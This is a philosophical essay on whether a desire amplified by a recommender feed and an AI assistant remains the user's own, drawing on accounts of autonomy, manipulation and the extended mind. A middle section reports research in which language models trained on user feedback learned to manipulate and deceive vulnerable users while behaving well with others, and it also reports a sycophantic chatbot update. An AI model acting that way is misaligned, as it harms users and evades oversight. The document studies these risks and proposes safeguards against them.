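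Anyone who treats the two influences differently has to reject the step from one case to the next. Mele can do so by pointing to whether the process bypassed the person's control over her mental life. The line may be blurred, but a difference of degree can still matter. A mother who mentions the sea once a month and an assistant that brings it up every evening both influence Ana. No exact number of mentions separates them, but she could still find the mother easy to ignore and the assistant hard to ignore. In the illustrative model, a small difference of degree changes the outcome, because her want settles when the exaggeration is 1.3 but grows without limit at 4/3. This shows that a series of small steps can lead to something very different, but not that the want stops being hers at that point.

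### Wants that other people supply

Galbraith and Hayek's dispute about advertising also concerned where wants come from. Galbraith compared people who praise production for satisfying wants that it creates to an onlooker who applauds a squirrel for keeping up with a wheel it is turning itself. Hayek replied that people learn nearly all their cultivated wants from others. Copp (2007), in *Autonomy and the Social Construction of Values*, goes further. He suggests that people might have no values at all without the influence of culture, family and friends, so living in a society seems to be a precondition of governing oneself.

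Despite Hayek's reply, Galbraith still has a good point that when a producer has stirred up a want, its strength is poor evidence of how much good it does to satisfy it.

Galbraith's argument gives Ana more reason to doubt the value of scrolling than the value of moving to a harbour town. The feed satisfies her wish to look at harbours and did a lot to create it, so her enjoyment of scrolling is weak evidence that the feed is good for her. But the feed can't satisfy her wish to live beside a harbour. Whether living there would make her happy depends on the town, the winters and the people she meets, none of which the feed controls.

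People can also lose wants to suit their circumstances. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), Jon Elster uses the fable of a fox who finds he can't reach some grapes and decides he doesn't want them. Elster calls this adaptive preference formation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he distinguishes it from learning by describing it as an unconscious process that spares people the discomfort of wanting what they can't have.

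Nobody manipulated the fox, and Ana's desire for the coast could have begun in a similar way, without any machine. Suppose she had hoped to buy a flat in the city, but a bank refused her a mortgage. Over the following months the city began to seem noisy and shallow, and the coast, where houses were cheaper, grew more attractive. She would then have looked longer at harbours, and the feed would have shown her more of them. Part of the desire it amplified would have begun as sour grapes. Elster notes that learning, unlike adaptation, isn't undone when the old options return. If the bank later approved the mortgage and Ana lost interest in the coast within a week, she probably hadn't learned much about what suits her.

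A feed can also encourage this kind of adaptation. If it never shows Ana a flat in the city that she could afford, she may stop thinking of buying one as an option, even though the feed doesn't prevent her from doing so.

Philosophers disagree about whether adaptive preferences, which people form in response to their circumstances, can be their own. Martha Nussbaum describes poor working women in India who stay with violent husbands. Some of these women regard the abuse as something women have to put up with. Some theorists treat such preferences as clear cases of lost autonomy. Marilyn Friedman argues that a woman who stays because of religious or moral norms she really cares about may still be choosing autonomously, although her reflections under those conditions are less likely to be reliable. On Friedman's view, to tell whether an adaptive preference is a person's own, one has to know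 whether the person's reflection shows what she cares about.

### Taking part in the change

Nora Ammann asks how much control a person had over a change in their own values. In a series of essays that includes *Premise one* (2023), she argues that people's values can change, that some of these changes are legitimate and others are not, and that AI systems can influence how values change. She takes the word "legitimate" from political philosophy, where it refers to an institution's procedures. A legitimate change is therefore one that came about in an acceptable way, whether or not the new values are good.

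Ammann looks at the process because it is unclear which values to judge the result by. The philosopher L. A. Paul discusses experiences, such as becoming a parent, that change what people value. Choosing such an experience may look irrational by a person's old values and rational by her new ones. Ana's move, for example, could look reckless to her in January and obviously right in December.

Ammann gives three examples of people who come to love jazz. Daniel falls asleep at a concert but suspects the music has some value he can't yet hear, so he spends several weeks listening to it attentively. Elsa joins a cult that uses drugs and psychological pressure to make its members love jazz. Finley has no opinion of jazz until a recommender supplies a lot of videos about it, and a few weeks later is obsessed. Ammann considers Daniel's change legitimate and Elsa's illegitimate. She thinks the key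 difference is how far each of them determined the process and could still slow, stop or redirect it. Finley's case has some features of both.

Daniel's case draws on Agnes Callard's *Aspiration* (2018), which describes how people work to acquire values they do not yet have. Someone might take a music class to learn to love music that now bores her. She can't yet act on the reasons a music lover has, so she acts on what Callard calls proleptic reasons, which depend on an "inchoate, anticipatory, and indirect grasp of some good". Callard regards this as a rational way to change one's values, even though the person can't fully appreciate the new value until she has it.

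Taking an active part in a change of desire isn't enough to make the change legitimate. Ana was active in every round, stopping at pictures, opening house listings, and answering and agreeing with the assistant. But she did most of this for the next picture, a pleasant chat or a break from work. Daniel listened to jazz in order to appreciate it, whereas Ana came to care about the coast as a side effect of looking at pictures of it.

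The same taps could have been part of an aspiration. Suppose Ana had suspected in January that a slower life by the water was good in some way she was too busy to appreciate, and had filled her feed with harbours to find out. The app's records could be identical, and her desire could grow just as quickly. But on Callard's account, she would have been working towards the desire instead of merely ending up with it.

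Ana may not be able to tell the two apart from memory either, because she could remember a passing pleasure as the first sign of a deeper value. A January message in which she told a friend she wanted to give the idea a serious try would be much better evidence.

Ammann's requirement that people can change course is easier to check, but it too is a matter of degree. Ana could have deleted the app at any time, but the later she did so, the less it would have undone. In the version of the illustrative model with a moving resting level, her want ends up about 7% above its original level if she quits after ten rounds and about 50% above it if she quits after fifty. She is also less likely to quit as the desire grows, because she has less reason to want it to stop.

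One reader of Ammann's essays objected that people sometimes have good reason to give up the chance to turn back, as when they cross a hanging bridge where stopping halfway is dangerous. Ammann accepts that her criterion will rule out some good changes. It would even forbid pressing a button that magically made everyone peaceful. She still prefers it because she thinks abandoning it risks much worse outcomes.

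In a later essay, *Risks from causing illegitimate value change (performative predictors)*, Ammann argues that a system can improve its predictions by changing the person it is predicting. An assistant might get better at guessing what its user wants for dinner by narrowing her tastes until she always asked for a burger and fries. In a comment, a researcher who had worked on the baseline of natural preference shifts disagreed in part, pointing out that most recommenders choose whatever is most likely to get a click now, and that clickbait may make people less predictable later. The researcher also argued that good intentions would not solve the problem, because even a designer who wanted only what users wanted would have to specify which changes in their values were legitimate.

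Ammann writes that people whose values change in this way are not meaningfully involved in the change. That goes too far for a case like Ana's, because without her responses the feed could not have detected a longing for harbours or returned it to her.

### The person's own part in the history

In the cases of Beth, Elsa and the first Plum, an outsider with a plan introduces the change. It is hard to find such an outsider in Ana's history. The feed showed her harbours because she had stopped at one, and the assistant praised the coast because she had mentioned it. At each step, the system responded to something she had done or said, but by the second round its earlier responses had already influenced what she did and said.

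In the illustrative model, the causes of Ana's want become mixed. When her want is at its original level of 1, a system with an exaggeration of 1.2 adds 0.06 to it in a round. By the time her want has reached 2.5, the system adds 0.15 a round, of which 0.06 is a response to the original 1 and 0.09 is a response to the 1.5 added since. The system is then mostly amplifying the results of its own earlier amplification, but Ana's original liking is still a cause of everything it has added.

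This is why Ana's history is so much harder to undo in thought than Beth's. The brainwashers replaced Beth's old values with different ones at a particular time, so it is fairly clear what she would have to get back. If Ana sets aside everything the system influenced, she also has to discard most of a year of her own choices, including her visit to the town in February, but if she keeps everything she helped to cause, she has to keep the whole desire.

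Tracing Ana's desire further back doesn't lead to a pure starting point either. Her original liking for the sea may have come from a similar loop. Her parents might have taken her back to the beach because she laughed at the waves, and she might have liked it more each time. But unlike a feed that only follows her reactions, parents have their own reasons to interrupt the loop. They get bored with the beach, run out of money or insist on the mountains one summer.

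Ana's part in the history makes the resulting desire only partly hers. Her early choices gave it a direction, and if she had stopped at a ski lodge instead of a harbour, she might now be longing for the Alps. But the strength of the desire also depends on how much the system exaggerated, which she didn't choose and probably didn't know about. She is a little like someone who writes a cheque for £100 and finds that the bank has paid the right person £250.

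For a linked system, it may therefore be more useful to ask who controlled the exaggeration than where the desire came from. Suppose the app had a clearly explained slider for how strongly it favoured things like those Ana had already chosen. If she had turned it up in January to find out whether the coast could matter to her, the result would more plausibly be her own than if it had come from a setting she never knew about. The slider would also make Christman's first condition easier to apply, because her choice of setting would be evidence of whether she resisted the process. A choice made in January would be better evidence than one made in December, because by then a year of the old setting would have strengthened her desire to turn the slider up.

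## Whose purposes the system serves

The company behind Ana's feed set the exaggeration and gains when she stays in the app longer. This suggests another way to tell her own will apart from a desire that a machine has strengthened. A returned desire would stop being hers when someone steers the process towards ends she doesn't share. The proposal fits some earlier cases well. The mother who asked her son about giving patients bad news was thinking of his good, while the dean who hired brainwashers for Beth wanted more publications.

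But a desire can still be a person's own when someone else benefits from it. A bookseller profits from a customer's love of novels, for example, and the love is still the customer's. The proposal therefore needs an account of the wrong kind of steering, which philosophers usually call manipulation.

### Three accounts of manipulation

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) gives the example of Irving, who wants Tonya to change her plans but has no good reasons left to give her. He might charm her, nag her, exaggerate the advantages, or make her doubt her own judgement until she relies on his. Most people would call all these tactics manipulative, but it is hard to say what they have in common.

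In *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019) define manipulation as intentionally and covertly influencing someone's decisions by targeting and exploiting their weaknesses. Influence is covert if the person is unaware of it and couldn't easily discover it by trying to work out what was affecting them. Susser and colleagues argue that people can take influences they know about into account when deciding. They worry about digital systems because these can learn when a particular person is easy to influence. In 2017, for example, an Australian newspaper reported that Facebook claimed it could tell when teenagers felt insecure or worthless. Facebook said it had never used this ability to target advertisements.

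Ana knows that her app recommends houses it predicts she will like, but the influence is hidden because she doesn't know that the app exaggerates and couldn't easily find out. It is less clear whether the influence exploits a weakness. An assistant that raises the subject when she is tired exploits one, but liking the sea is not a weakness.

Klenk, in *(Online) Manipulation*, objects that some manipulation happens in plain view. His example is Zaire, an expert in online advertising who has no plans to have children. As her thirtieth birthday approaches, she sees more and more advertisements for baby products. She knows exactly how the targeting works and tries to ignore it, but she begins to doubt her decision. The view that manipulation has to be hidden implies that nobody has manipulated her.

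Klenk also describes a car salesperson who plays on a buyer's pride by asking what his colleagues would think if they saw him in the car. On the hidden-influence account, if the buyer sees through this, the salesperson hasn't manipulated him. Susser and colleagues would call it a failed attempt. Klenk replies that whether it counts as manipulation should depend on what the salesperson does, not on how alert the buyer is. Otherwise victims seem partly at fault for not noticing, and governments have an excuse to educate users instead of restraining companies. Calling it a failed attempt is reasonable in the buyer's case, but it doesn't help with Zaire's, because the advertisements worked on her.

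In a 1996 paper that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, Robert Noggle defines manipulative action as an attempt to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the ideals that govern them. A belief falls short if it is false, an emotion if it doesn't suit the situation, and attention if it dwells on something that matters little to the choice. Werner explains in *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation* that the relevant ideals are the influencer's own.

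Two designers might each fill Ana's feed with sunlit harbours and leave out the winters. The first thinks that anyone choosing where to live should consider the winters, but he leaves them out because they make people close the app, so he manipulates her. The second loves the coast and believes that the winters don't matter. On Noggle's account she doesn't manipulate Ana, although Ana sees the same pictures. Some philosophers avoid this result by asking whether the belief or emotion that the influence produces is actually faulty, whatever the influencer thinks of it.

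A third designer has no opinion about winters. He tries thousands of layouts and keeps whichever holds people longest. Noggle's account has little to say about him, but Klenk's fits him well. On that account, a person manipulates someone if he meets two conditions:

1. he aims to get her to do, think or feel something by a certain method;
2. he disregards whether that method reveals to her any reasons she may have for doing, thinking or feeling it.

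The third designer would have used his layout whether or not it told Ana anything useful about the coast. Klenk first called such influence "careless" but now prefers "indifferent" in *Rethinking Manipulation*, because "careless" suggested laziness, and manipulators are often cunning planners.

This account is broad enough to include parents who distract a toddler instead of explaining, and officials who put salad at eye level because that works better than a leaflet. Klenk accepts this and suspects that such manipulation is often permissible. He also says that he has defined manipulative action, not what it is to be manipulated. We can therefore use his account to criticize the third designer, but doing so settles nothing about Ana's desire.

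### Systems without intentions

The designers may never have thought about anyone moving house. They set up a system to maximise viewing time, and it selected videos of harbours. Accounts of manipulation differ on whether the system itself can manipulate.

Susser and colleagues require manipulation to be intentional, so a ranking algorithm cannot manipulate anyone by itself, though a company can use it to manipulate people. Noggle's account excludes the algorithm for two reasons: it attempts nothing in his sense, and it has no ideals for Ana to fall short of. An account based on whether Ana's attitudes really are faulty could include the algorithm, but only if it dropped the requirement of an attempt.

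An algorithm can easily meet Klenk's second condition, because a system that scores pictures by viewing time takes no account of whether they reveal reasons. The first condition is harder to meet, because it is doubtful whether maximising a score counts as aiming at something. Klenk leaves open whether a recommender is an agent of manipulation or only a tool. Cardiff University's *Types of Social Influence and Manipulation Without Intention* proposes looking for influence that is non-accidental, whether or not anyone intends it, and gives recommender systems and generative AI as examples.

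If a software fault showed harbours to everybody for a week, its effect on Ana would be an accident. But her feed shows her harbours because they have kept her looking before. The feed has selected this influence for its effect on her, even if nobody intended that effect.

A platform can't excuse how it influences people just by arguing that it has to show posts in some order and that any order will influence them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy has a good reply to this kind of argument. Jones is on his way to a job interview in a subway car so crowded that he is bound to bump into people. He deliberately bumps a rival candidate out of the door just as it closes. The fact that some bumping was unavoidable doesn't excuse what he did to his rival.

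### How optimisation can favour changing the person

A system can end up selecting influences that change people's wants because changed people score better. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, give a mathematical model of how this happens. In the standard model of a machine that makes decisions, there are states of the world, actions, probabilities of moving from one state to another, and a fixed reward function that scores each step. Carroll and colleagues let the reward function change. Their dynamic-reward model has five parts:

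*M* = ⟨*S*, Θ, *A*, *T*, *R*θ⟩

*S* is the set of states and *A* the set of actions. Each θ in Θ is a condition the person's mind might be in, including her preferences, beliefs and emotions. *R*θ is the reward function of a person in that condition. *T* gives the probability of the next state and the next θ, given the current state, the current θ and the machine's action. One action can therefore change the world, the person who judges it, or both, and the same person can score the same step differently at different times.

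In their main example, a system can either show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Before the system influences him, Bob hates the idea, and he scores the first exposure at −100. That exposure turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he scores each later one at +100. Doing nothing scores 0. Over three rounds, converting Bob scores −100 + 100 + 100 = 100, so a system that adds up his reactions as they come will do better by converting him than by doing nothing.

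Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for cases in which a single irreversible action changes a person's wants. If the person's long-run average score would be higher after the change than the best average possible without it, a system that plans far enough ahead will always do better by making the change, because the higher average eventually outweighs the one-off loss. Suppose Ana taps ten times an evening. The system can make her keener by showing her pictures she doesn't yet care for. This loses 20 taps in all, but afterwards she taps eleven times an evening, which makes up the loss after 20 evenings. The system therefore has a reason to change her if it counts a whole year's taps, but not if it counts only this week's.

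Making a system plan less far ahead isn't a complete remedy, because some influence is rewarded immediately. Clickbait gets a click today but makes people trust the recommendations less later, and only a system that plans further ahead would take that loss of trust into account. According to Carroll and colleagues, this was one reason YouTube explored planning over longer periods.

The model does not show whether a change is bad. Carroll and colleagues point out that a different story with the same numbers can make the influence look desirable. Suppose Bob hates his first jazz lesson and loves all the later ones. The scores could be identical, and many people would think the teacher had done him a favour.

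### Earlier, current and final wants

The two Bobs disagree, so a designer has to decide which one the system should satisfy. The designer can compute the total from Bob's wants at each moment, at the start, or at the end.

Scoring each experience by what the person wants at the time is the rule that turns Bob into a conspiracy theorist. It seems the fairest choice because the person who has the experience also scores it. Recommenders trained on engagement over time come close to this rule, since each click comes from the user as he is at that moment.

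Judging outcomes by Bob's original wants protects him if he starts in his natural condition. But if he is already a conspiracy theorist when he starts using the system, it will keep him that way. If he began to recover by chance, it would convert him again, against his current wishes. Carroll and colleagues call this lock-in.

This rule can also push a person away from the wants it is meant to serve. In an example that Carroll and colleagues adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it makes him unhappy. His assistant talks him into it, but he discovers that he hates being a poet and scores every further step at −10. The assistant keeps encouraging him because he would have approved on the first day.

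Using people's final wants has some merit, because people are often better judges of an experience after they have had it. But this rule gives a system the most freedom to change people. Converting Bob is now worthwhile in a single round, because his original −100 never counts. Carroll and colleagues liken this to the usual way of training chat assistants, in which people compare answers after reading them. An assistant can do well by getting the reader to like its answer by any means, including flattery and leaving things out.

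Ana's year went very well if we judge it by what she wanted at the end. She now wants the coast two and a half times as much as she did at the start, and the app has shown her little else.

Carroll and colleagues consider five other rules, which also have problems:

| Rule for scoring the system | What goes wrong |
|---|---|
| Use the wants the person would have had without the system | It cannot help her improve on those wants, and it still pushes Derek into poetry |
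| Use current wants, but forbid any effect on how wants develop | Often the system may do nothing at all |
| Use only the next reaction | It favours clickbait |
| Use one chosen set of wants, such as those of a better-informed self | Someone has to choose the set, and serving it can still push the person away from it |
| Act only if no possible version of the person would rather the system had done nothing | With Bob, the system may only do nothing |

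They conclude that there may be no straightforward solution, but they remain cautiously optimistic because people manage to help one another acceptably without a theory of whose wants should count when someone changes.

### Whether trained systems act on the incentive

A scoring rule can reward changing people even if no system learns how to do it. However, a recommender did learn how in the purpose-built 2022 simulation that compared preference shifts with baselines.

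In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained language models, acting as chat assistants, to get good feedback from simulated users. Some of these users rewarded manipulative or deceptive answers, and the models reliably learned to give such answers. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable in this way, the models learned to identify them and treated everyone else properly, which would make the behaviour hard to catch in an ordinary check. Extra safety training and filtering helped in some settings but led to subtler manipulation in others. The researchers had decided which users would be vulnerable, so the experiment shows that models can find such people but doesn't measure how common they are.

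Something similar happened with real users in April 2025, when an update made ChatGPT much more flattering and OpenAI withdrew it. The company said it had added thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward in training, and that this had probably weakened the reward that had kept sycophancy in check. The update included several changes, so the episode doesn't show how much the ratings contributed. It also doesn't show that the system learned to make people easier to please, only that it learned to please them.

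The 2026 findings of Sharma and colleagues on users' ratings, and of Cheng and colleagues on agreeable assistants, suggest that the incentive also exists in everyday use. A company that trained its assistant on approval or return visits could reward flattery and distortion. But what a model learns also depends on the rest of its training, and Anthropic reports a decline in sycophancy, which suggests that developers can partly counteract the incentive.

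### Designing against it

One remedy is to penalise changes in what people want. Kanwal and Tran would set two limits on how far a person's preferences may depart from a baseline. One caps the departure at any moment, and the other caps the total over all rounds.

In the illustrative model of amplification, one possible baseline is an exact mirror, which would have kept Ana's want at 1. With an exaggeration of 1.2, the gap between her want and this baseline passes 0.5 after ten rounds. If the cap were 0.5, the designers would have to keep the exaggeration below about 1.11.

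Kanwal and Tran describe the first cap as a limit on the speed of change, but their formula restricts the size of the gap, so it applies equally to slow and fast changes. The second cap limits the total gap across rounds, so any constant gap eventually uses up the allowance. A gap of 0.1, for example, uses up an allowance of 5 in 50 rounds. This has an odd result: if someone learned to love music through an app and went on loving it, the app would eventually exceed its limit.

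Another remedy is to remove the system's reward for influencing people's wants, without restricting the influence itself. If a system is scored on how well it satisfies the wants Ana would have had without it, it gains nothing directly by making her easier to please. This would deal with Bob's case but not Derek's, in which the change is a side effect of giving him what he wanted. It also wouldn't stop ordinary amplification, which needs no incentive, as with the "oracle" that Jiang and colleagues simulated.

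Kanwal and Tran combine their limits on influence with four other conditions for acceptable change:

- **Inner coherence:** the system should not set a person's momentary wants, goals, commitments and values against one another beyond a set tolerance. A system could satisfy this by talking Ana out of her attachment to her friends.
- **Reflective endorsement:** the person should approve of the course of events when she looks back at the end. Bob the conspiracy theorist would, so this condition shares the weakness of judging by final wants.
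- **Epistemic integrity:** factual errors in the beliefs that shape her preferences should not be expected to grow.
- **Empowerment under uncertainty:** the less sure the system is of what she wants, the more it should keep her options open. An unsure assistant might suggest that Ana rent by the harbour for a month before it drafts her resignation letter.

The third condition is the most useful for Ana. An auditor could ask her in January and again in December how many people who move to the coast come back within a year, and compare her answers with the actual number. If her feed has hidden the people who came back, her second answer will probably be less accurate. The auditor can check this without deciding whose desire it is.

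Because a system has to meet all five conditions, one condition may catch a problem that another misses, as the limits on influence would in Bob's case. But Kanwal and Tran offer a sketch without experiments and don't specify how large the limits should be. They also accept that no intervention is an unsuitable baseline when a person is already on a harmful course, as in addiction.

People could have a say in how their preferences change. *Recognising the importance of preference change* (Franklin, Ashton and colleagues, 2022) uses the term "preference-change preferences" for what people want about how their preferences form. Ana might not mind becoming fonder of the coast through visits and conversations, but she might object if this happened through repetition late at night. If the app had asked her about this in January, it could have followed those wishes as well as her wish for houses.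 This seems closer to serving her purposes than any rule about which Ana to please, though she would have to foresee influences she has never experienced.

### What the law prohibits

Article 5 of the EU AI Act prohibits some manipulative systems, and these prohibitions have applied since February 2025. The 2021 draft that Franklin and colleagues quote covered subliminal techniques that distort a person's behaviour and cause physical or psychological harm. The final text is broader. It covers subliminal techniques and also purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones, if they meet these conditions:

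- their objective or their effect is to materially distort people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision;
- people therefore take a decision that they would not otherwise have taken;
- this causes significant harm to them or to others, or is reasonably likely to.

A second prohibition covers systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability, or a specific social or economic situation. For it to apply, the system must also materially distort behaviour and cause, or be likely to cause, significant harm.

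The words "or their effect" mean that a company can break the law without intending to distort anyone's behaviour. But Ana would have a hard case to make. Her app's ranking may be neither subliminal nor purposefully manipulative, and being tired in the evening is not among the listed vulnerabilities. She would also have to show that she wouldn't have resigned otherwise, which raises the difficulties of choosing a baseline. And if she is happy on the coast, there may be no harm. The law protects people from damaging decisions, so a company could give someone a desire that isn't her own without breaking the law.

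### A loyal machine and a selfish salesman

The proposal can go wrong in both directions. Suppose Ana runs an assistant on her own computer. No company profits from it, her data stays at home, and it is built only to please her. In *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, Gârbacea (2026) argues for assistants that adapt to each user, because a model trained on everyone's averaged preferences may suit nobody. She concedes that such assistants could create filter bubbles, lock in users' values and manipulate them psychologically, but thinks developers can manage these risks by keeping some safety limits the same for everyone.

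Ana enjoys hearing about the coast, so her loyal assistant returns her desire 20% stronger each time. Her desire rises from 1 to 2.5, as it did with the commercial feed. She knows just as little about the exaggeration, and the machine has contributed just as much to the desire. If the commercial feed made it doubtful that the desire was hers, the loyal assistant does too, although it serves nobody else's ends.

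A defender of the proposal could say that the assistant served Ana's wish for a pleasant evening rather than her interest in choosing well. That may be right, but it abandons the idea that the trouble comes from other people's purposes. The defender would then have to say which of Ana's own purposes should count, and the rules for satisfying Bob failed on that same question.

In the opposite case, a man steps into a piano shop to get out of the rain. The salesman, who works on commission, gets him to play a few notes and tells him, as he tells everyone, that he has a remarkable ear. The man buys a piano, takes lessons, and plays nearly every day for forty years.

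The salesman complimented the man to earn a commission. On Noggle's account, this was manipulation if the salesman thought the compliment false. On Klenk's, it was manipulation because the salesman would have said whatever sold pianos. Yet it would be absurd to tell the man at seventy that his love of playing isn't his own. *Autonomy and online manipulation* argues that someone can be manipulated and still be fully autonomous, so a loss of autonomy needs separate evidence. The man can complain about how the salesman treated him, and perhaps about the price, but his desire to play now rests on forty years of music.

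The salesman also stopped once he had made his sale, and the man's desire had to last through scales, neighbours and bad teachers without him. Ana's feed is still there every evening. A person or system with its own purposes will often keep pushing after someone who cared about her would have stopped, so knowing whose purposes a system serves helps to predict how it will behave. A friend who saw Ana growing miserable at work would drop the subject of the coast for a while, but a feed that counts viewing time would drop it only if she stopped looking.

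Of Ana's two wants, only her wish to keep scrolling serves the company. The app earns nothing from her happiness by the sea. If she sends the letter and moves, she may have no further use for pictures of harbour houses, and the company will probably lose a user. It therefore does best with users who long for the coast every night but never leave the city.

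## Whether the machine can become part of the person

So far, this report has treated Ana and the machine as separate, which may be a mistake. If the feed and the assistant are parts of Ana, as her memory is, then nothing outside her has strengthened her desire. Asking whether the desire belongs to her or to the machine would be like asking whether it belongs to her or to her memory.

In the illustrative model, Ana's want follows the same equation as Ben's, although the feed has no effect on him. If the feed is part of Ana, that equation describes her alone, as it does Ben, and there is no outside contribution to measure.

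### Otto's notebook

The best-known argument for moving the boundary is in *The Extended Mind* (Clark and Chalmers, 1998). The paper begins with the computer game Tetris, in which players fit falling shapes into gaps. A player can rotate a shape in her head, which takes about a second, or press a button to rotate it on screen, which takes about 0.3 seconds, including the time to choose the button. Players often press the button to find out whether a shape will fit, not only to put it in place. Clark and Chalmers then imagine a brain implant that rotates shapes as fast as the button does. They think the implant's work would clearly count as thinking, and that the implant and the button differ only in location.

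"The Extended Mind" concludes that something outside the head is part of a person's thinking if it does a job that we would readily call thinking had it happened inside the head. Later writers call this the parity principle.

The argument about beliefs uses two people who want to visit the Museum of Modern Art in New York. Inga remembers that it is on 53rd Street and walks there. Otto has Alzheimer's disease and writes everything he learns in a notebook that he always carries. He looks up the address and walks there too. Inga believed that the museum was on 53rd Street before she thought about it, because the information was in her memory, ready to use. Clark and Chalmers argue that Otto also believed it before he looked, because the notebook does for him what memory does for her.

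One could say instead that Otto believes only that the address is in his notebook. Clark and Chalmers reply that this adds a pointless step to every explanation of what he does, just as it would to say that Inga walked to 53rd Street because she believed the address was in her memory.

They give four features that make the notebook a clear case:

1. Otto always has it, and rarely acts without consulting it when it is relevant.
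2. He can get the information easily.
3. He accepts what it says automatically.
4. He consciously accepted the information at some point in the past, and it is there because he did.

Clark and Chalmers regard the first three conditions as crucial but are less sure about the fourth, because a person might acquire a belief through subliminal perception or memory tampering.

### Desires outside the head

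Clark and Chalmers say much less about desires. They suggest that a waiter who knows a regular customer's tastes might hold that customer's beliefs about his favourite meals, and add in brackets that this might even count as extended desire. In the foreword to Clark's *Supersizing the mind*, Chalmers writes that his phone "harbors my desires", because it holds a memo of the dishes he likes at a local restaurant.

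Reading about a desire doesn't by itself make a person feel it. Suppose Ana lost her memory in an accident and read in the assistant's records that she wanted to live by the sea. She would learn something about herself, but she might not feel any wish to go. An address can guide Otto as soon as he reads it because he already wants to see the museum, but the record can't guide Ana in the same way unless she still cares about living by the sea. The philosopher Kim Sterelny makes the related point that wants and longings are much harder to imagine outside the head than facts like an address.

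Ana's desire to move to the coast is a better case for extended desire than the memo. She wants to move even while she is asleep or doing her accounts and feels no longing for the coast. Part of her desire is being ready to feel the pull, and to plan around it, whenever the subject comes up. If the feed revives the pull every evening, it helps keep her in that state. On this view, Ana and the app sustain the desire together. It isn't stored in the app, and it would weaken if either of them stopped.

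A waiter who remembers a customer's tastes could also change them. At first he remembers that the customer likes the sole. Then the owner buys too much lobster, and the waiter begins to say, "You always enjoy the lobster." The customer trusts him, orders it and comes to like it. The customer relies on the waiter's memory of his tastes as much as before, but it now includes a taste that the waiter introduced.

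### The extended will

Something outside a person can more easily become part of how they carry out an intention than part of their wanting. In *Procrastination and the Extended Will*, Heath and Anderson argue that people with good self-control often have ordinary willpower and arrange their lives so that they seldom need more. They call this distributed willpower.

Their main example is procrastination, which they model with hyperbolic discounting. People care less about good and bad outcomes that are further off, and the drop is steepest in the near future. A common formula divides the size of each outcome by one plus the delay in days. Suppose the unpleasantness of washing up is 5 tonight and 8 tomorrow, when the food has hardened. A week ago, these felt like 5/8 = 0.63 and 8/9 = 0.89, so a person planned to wash up tonight. Now they feel like 5 and 8/2 = 4, so she leaves the dishes and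 will regret it tomorrow. If her partner would complain this evening, with an unpleasantness of 2, waiting would feel like 4 + 2 = 6 and she would wash up.

The partner's complaint is one of many supports Heath and Anderson describe, some of them physical. A person can put running shoes in front of the coffee machine as a reminder to go for a run, lay out clothes the night before to make it easier to start, or use software that blocks the web to avoid wasting the morning. Students in their first years at college procrastinate much more than the general public, but this is weak evidence of how they will work elsewhere. Heath and Anderson suggest that the students have left behind the routines and parents they used to rely on.

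Anderson (2013), in *Extended will, procrastination, and executive autonomy*, defines executive autonomy as the ability to carry out one's own chosen intentions, and contrasts it with "legislative" autonomy. In Ana's case, the assistant drafted her resignation letter, which removed most of the effort of resigning and left her only the button to press. If she had already decided to resign, the draft extended her will in Heath and Anderson's sense. If she hadn't, it made it very easy to act on a decision she had not made. The help is the same in both cases, so a theory of the extended will can't show whether the decision was hers.

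Ana didn't set up this help for herself, but Heath and Anderson point out that many of the best supports are ones nobody chose for themselves. When television stations stopped broadcasting around midnight and the bars shut, people found it easier to go to bed on time. Heath and Anderson accept that praising such supports can sound paternalistic. Their argument works well for bedtime because people who stay up too late often regret it, which suggests that they wanted the sleep all along. Ana may never regret the letter, either because she wanted to move all along or because the feed has changed what she wants.

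Other people can also build supports that work against the person who uses them. Timms and Spurrett (2023) point out in *Hostile Scaffolding* that writing on the extended mind has mostly discussed helpful tools. Hostile scaffolding relies on the same capacity to think with the help of one's surroundings, but it exploits or undermines the user for someone else's benefit. Their examples include electronic gambling machines, which can flash lights and play music when they pay out 20 cents on a one-dollar bet. A player who relies on the machine to track how she is doing will then feel that she has won.

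If Timms and Spurrett are right, a close fit between a person and a device is no evidence that the device serves the person's interests. Ana pays her bills on time because her phone reminds her, and she has learned to act on its reminders without thinking. The same habit makes her open the app when it notifies her that a harbour house has become cheaper.

### An assistant is not a notebook

Ana's assistant easily meets the first two of Clark and Chalmers's conditions. She consults it about most things, and it answers within seconds. It sometimes goes offline, but Inga also loses access to her memory when she is asleep or drunk, and Clark and Chalmers don't think this threatens her beliefs.

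Under the third condition, the assistant becomes part of Ana's mind only if she trusts it without scrutiny. Otto doesn't check what his notebook says, and if Ana questioned her assistant's claims, it would be less like the notebook. This makes the condition a bad test of a person's own will, though it may be a reasonable account of where a mind ends. A flattering assistant would be part of a credulous user but not of a sceptical one, so the credulous user's desires would have the better claim to be free of outside influence.

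Other philosophers have proposed stricter conditions. Sterelny requires that the person has adapted the tool to her use and changed her habits to fit it. Robert Clowes requires that she can inspect and revise it, at least minimally. Ana's assistant fits her, but it did most of the adapting itself. She can read and correct a summary of what it remembers, which partly meets Clowes's condition, but she can't see how strongly it favours the coast.

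The fourth condition is harder for the assistant to meet. Otto's notebook gives him back exactly what he wrote, so its exaggeration in the illustrative model is 1. The assistant also writes new sentences, such as "You've always been someone who needs the sea." This sentence fails the condition when it first appears, because Ana hasn't yet accepted it. But if she replies "That's so true" and the assistant keeps a record of the exchange, the sentence will meet all four conditions the next time it comes up, and will look like an entry in Otto's notebook even though the assistant wrote it.

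Without the fourth condition, far worse things could count as part of a person. In *The Narrow Mind*, Gertler imagines Elsa, whose thoughts an evil demon controls. The demon never sleeps, Elsa gets his messages without effort, and she can't help believing them, so he meets the first three conditions. In Gertler's story he also meets the fourth, because Elsa once wanted to be rid of some unpleasant beliefs, took the demon for a good creature, and gave him permission to decide what she should think. Someone who accepts an assistant's terms of service and switches on its memory also gives a general permission without knowing what it will lead to, though an assistant has much less power than a demon.

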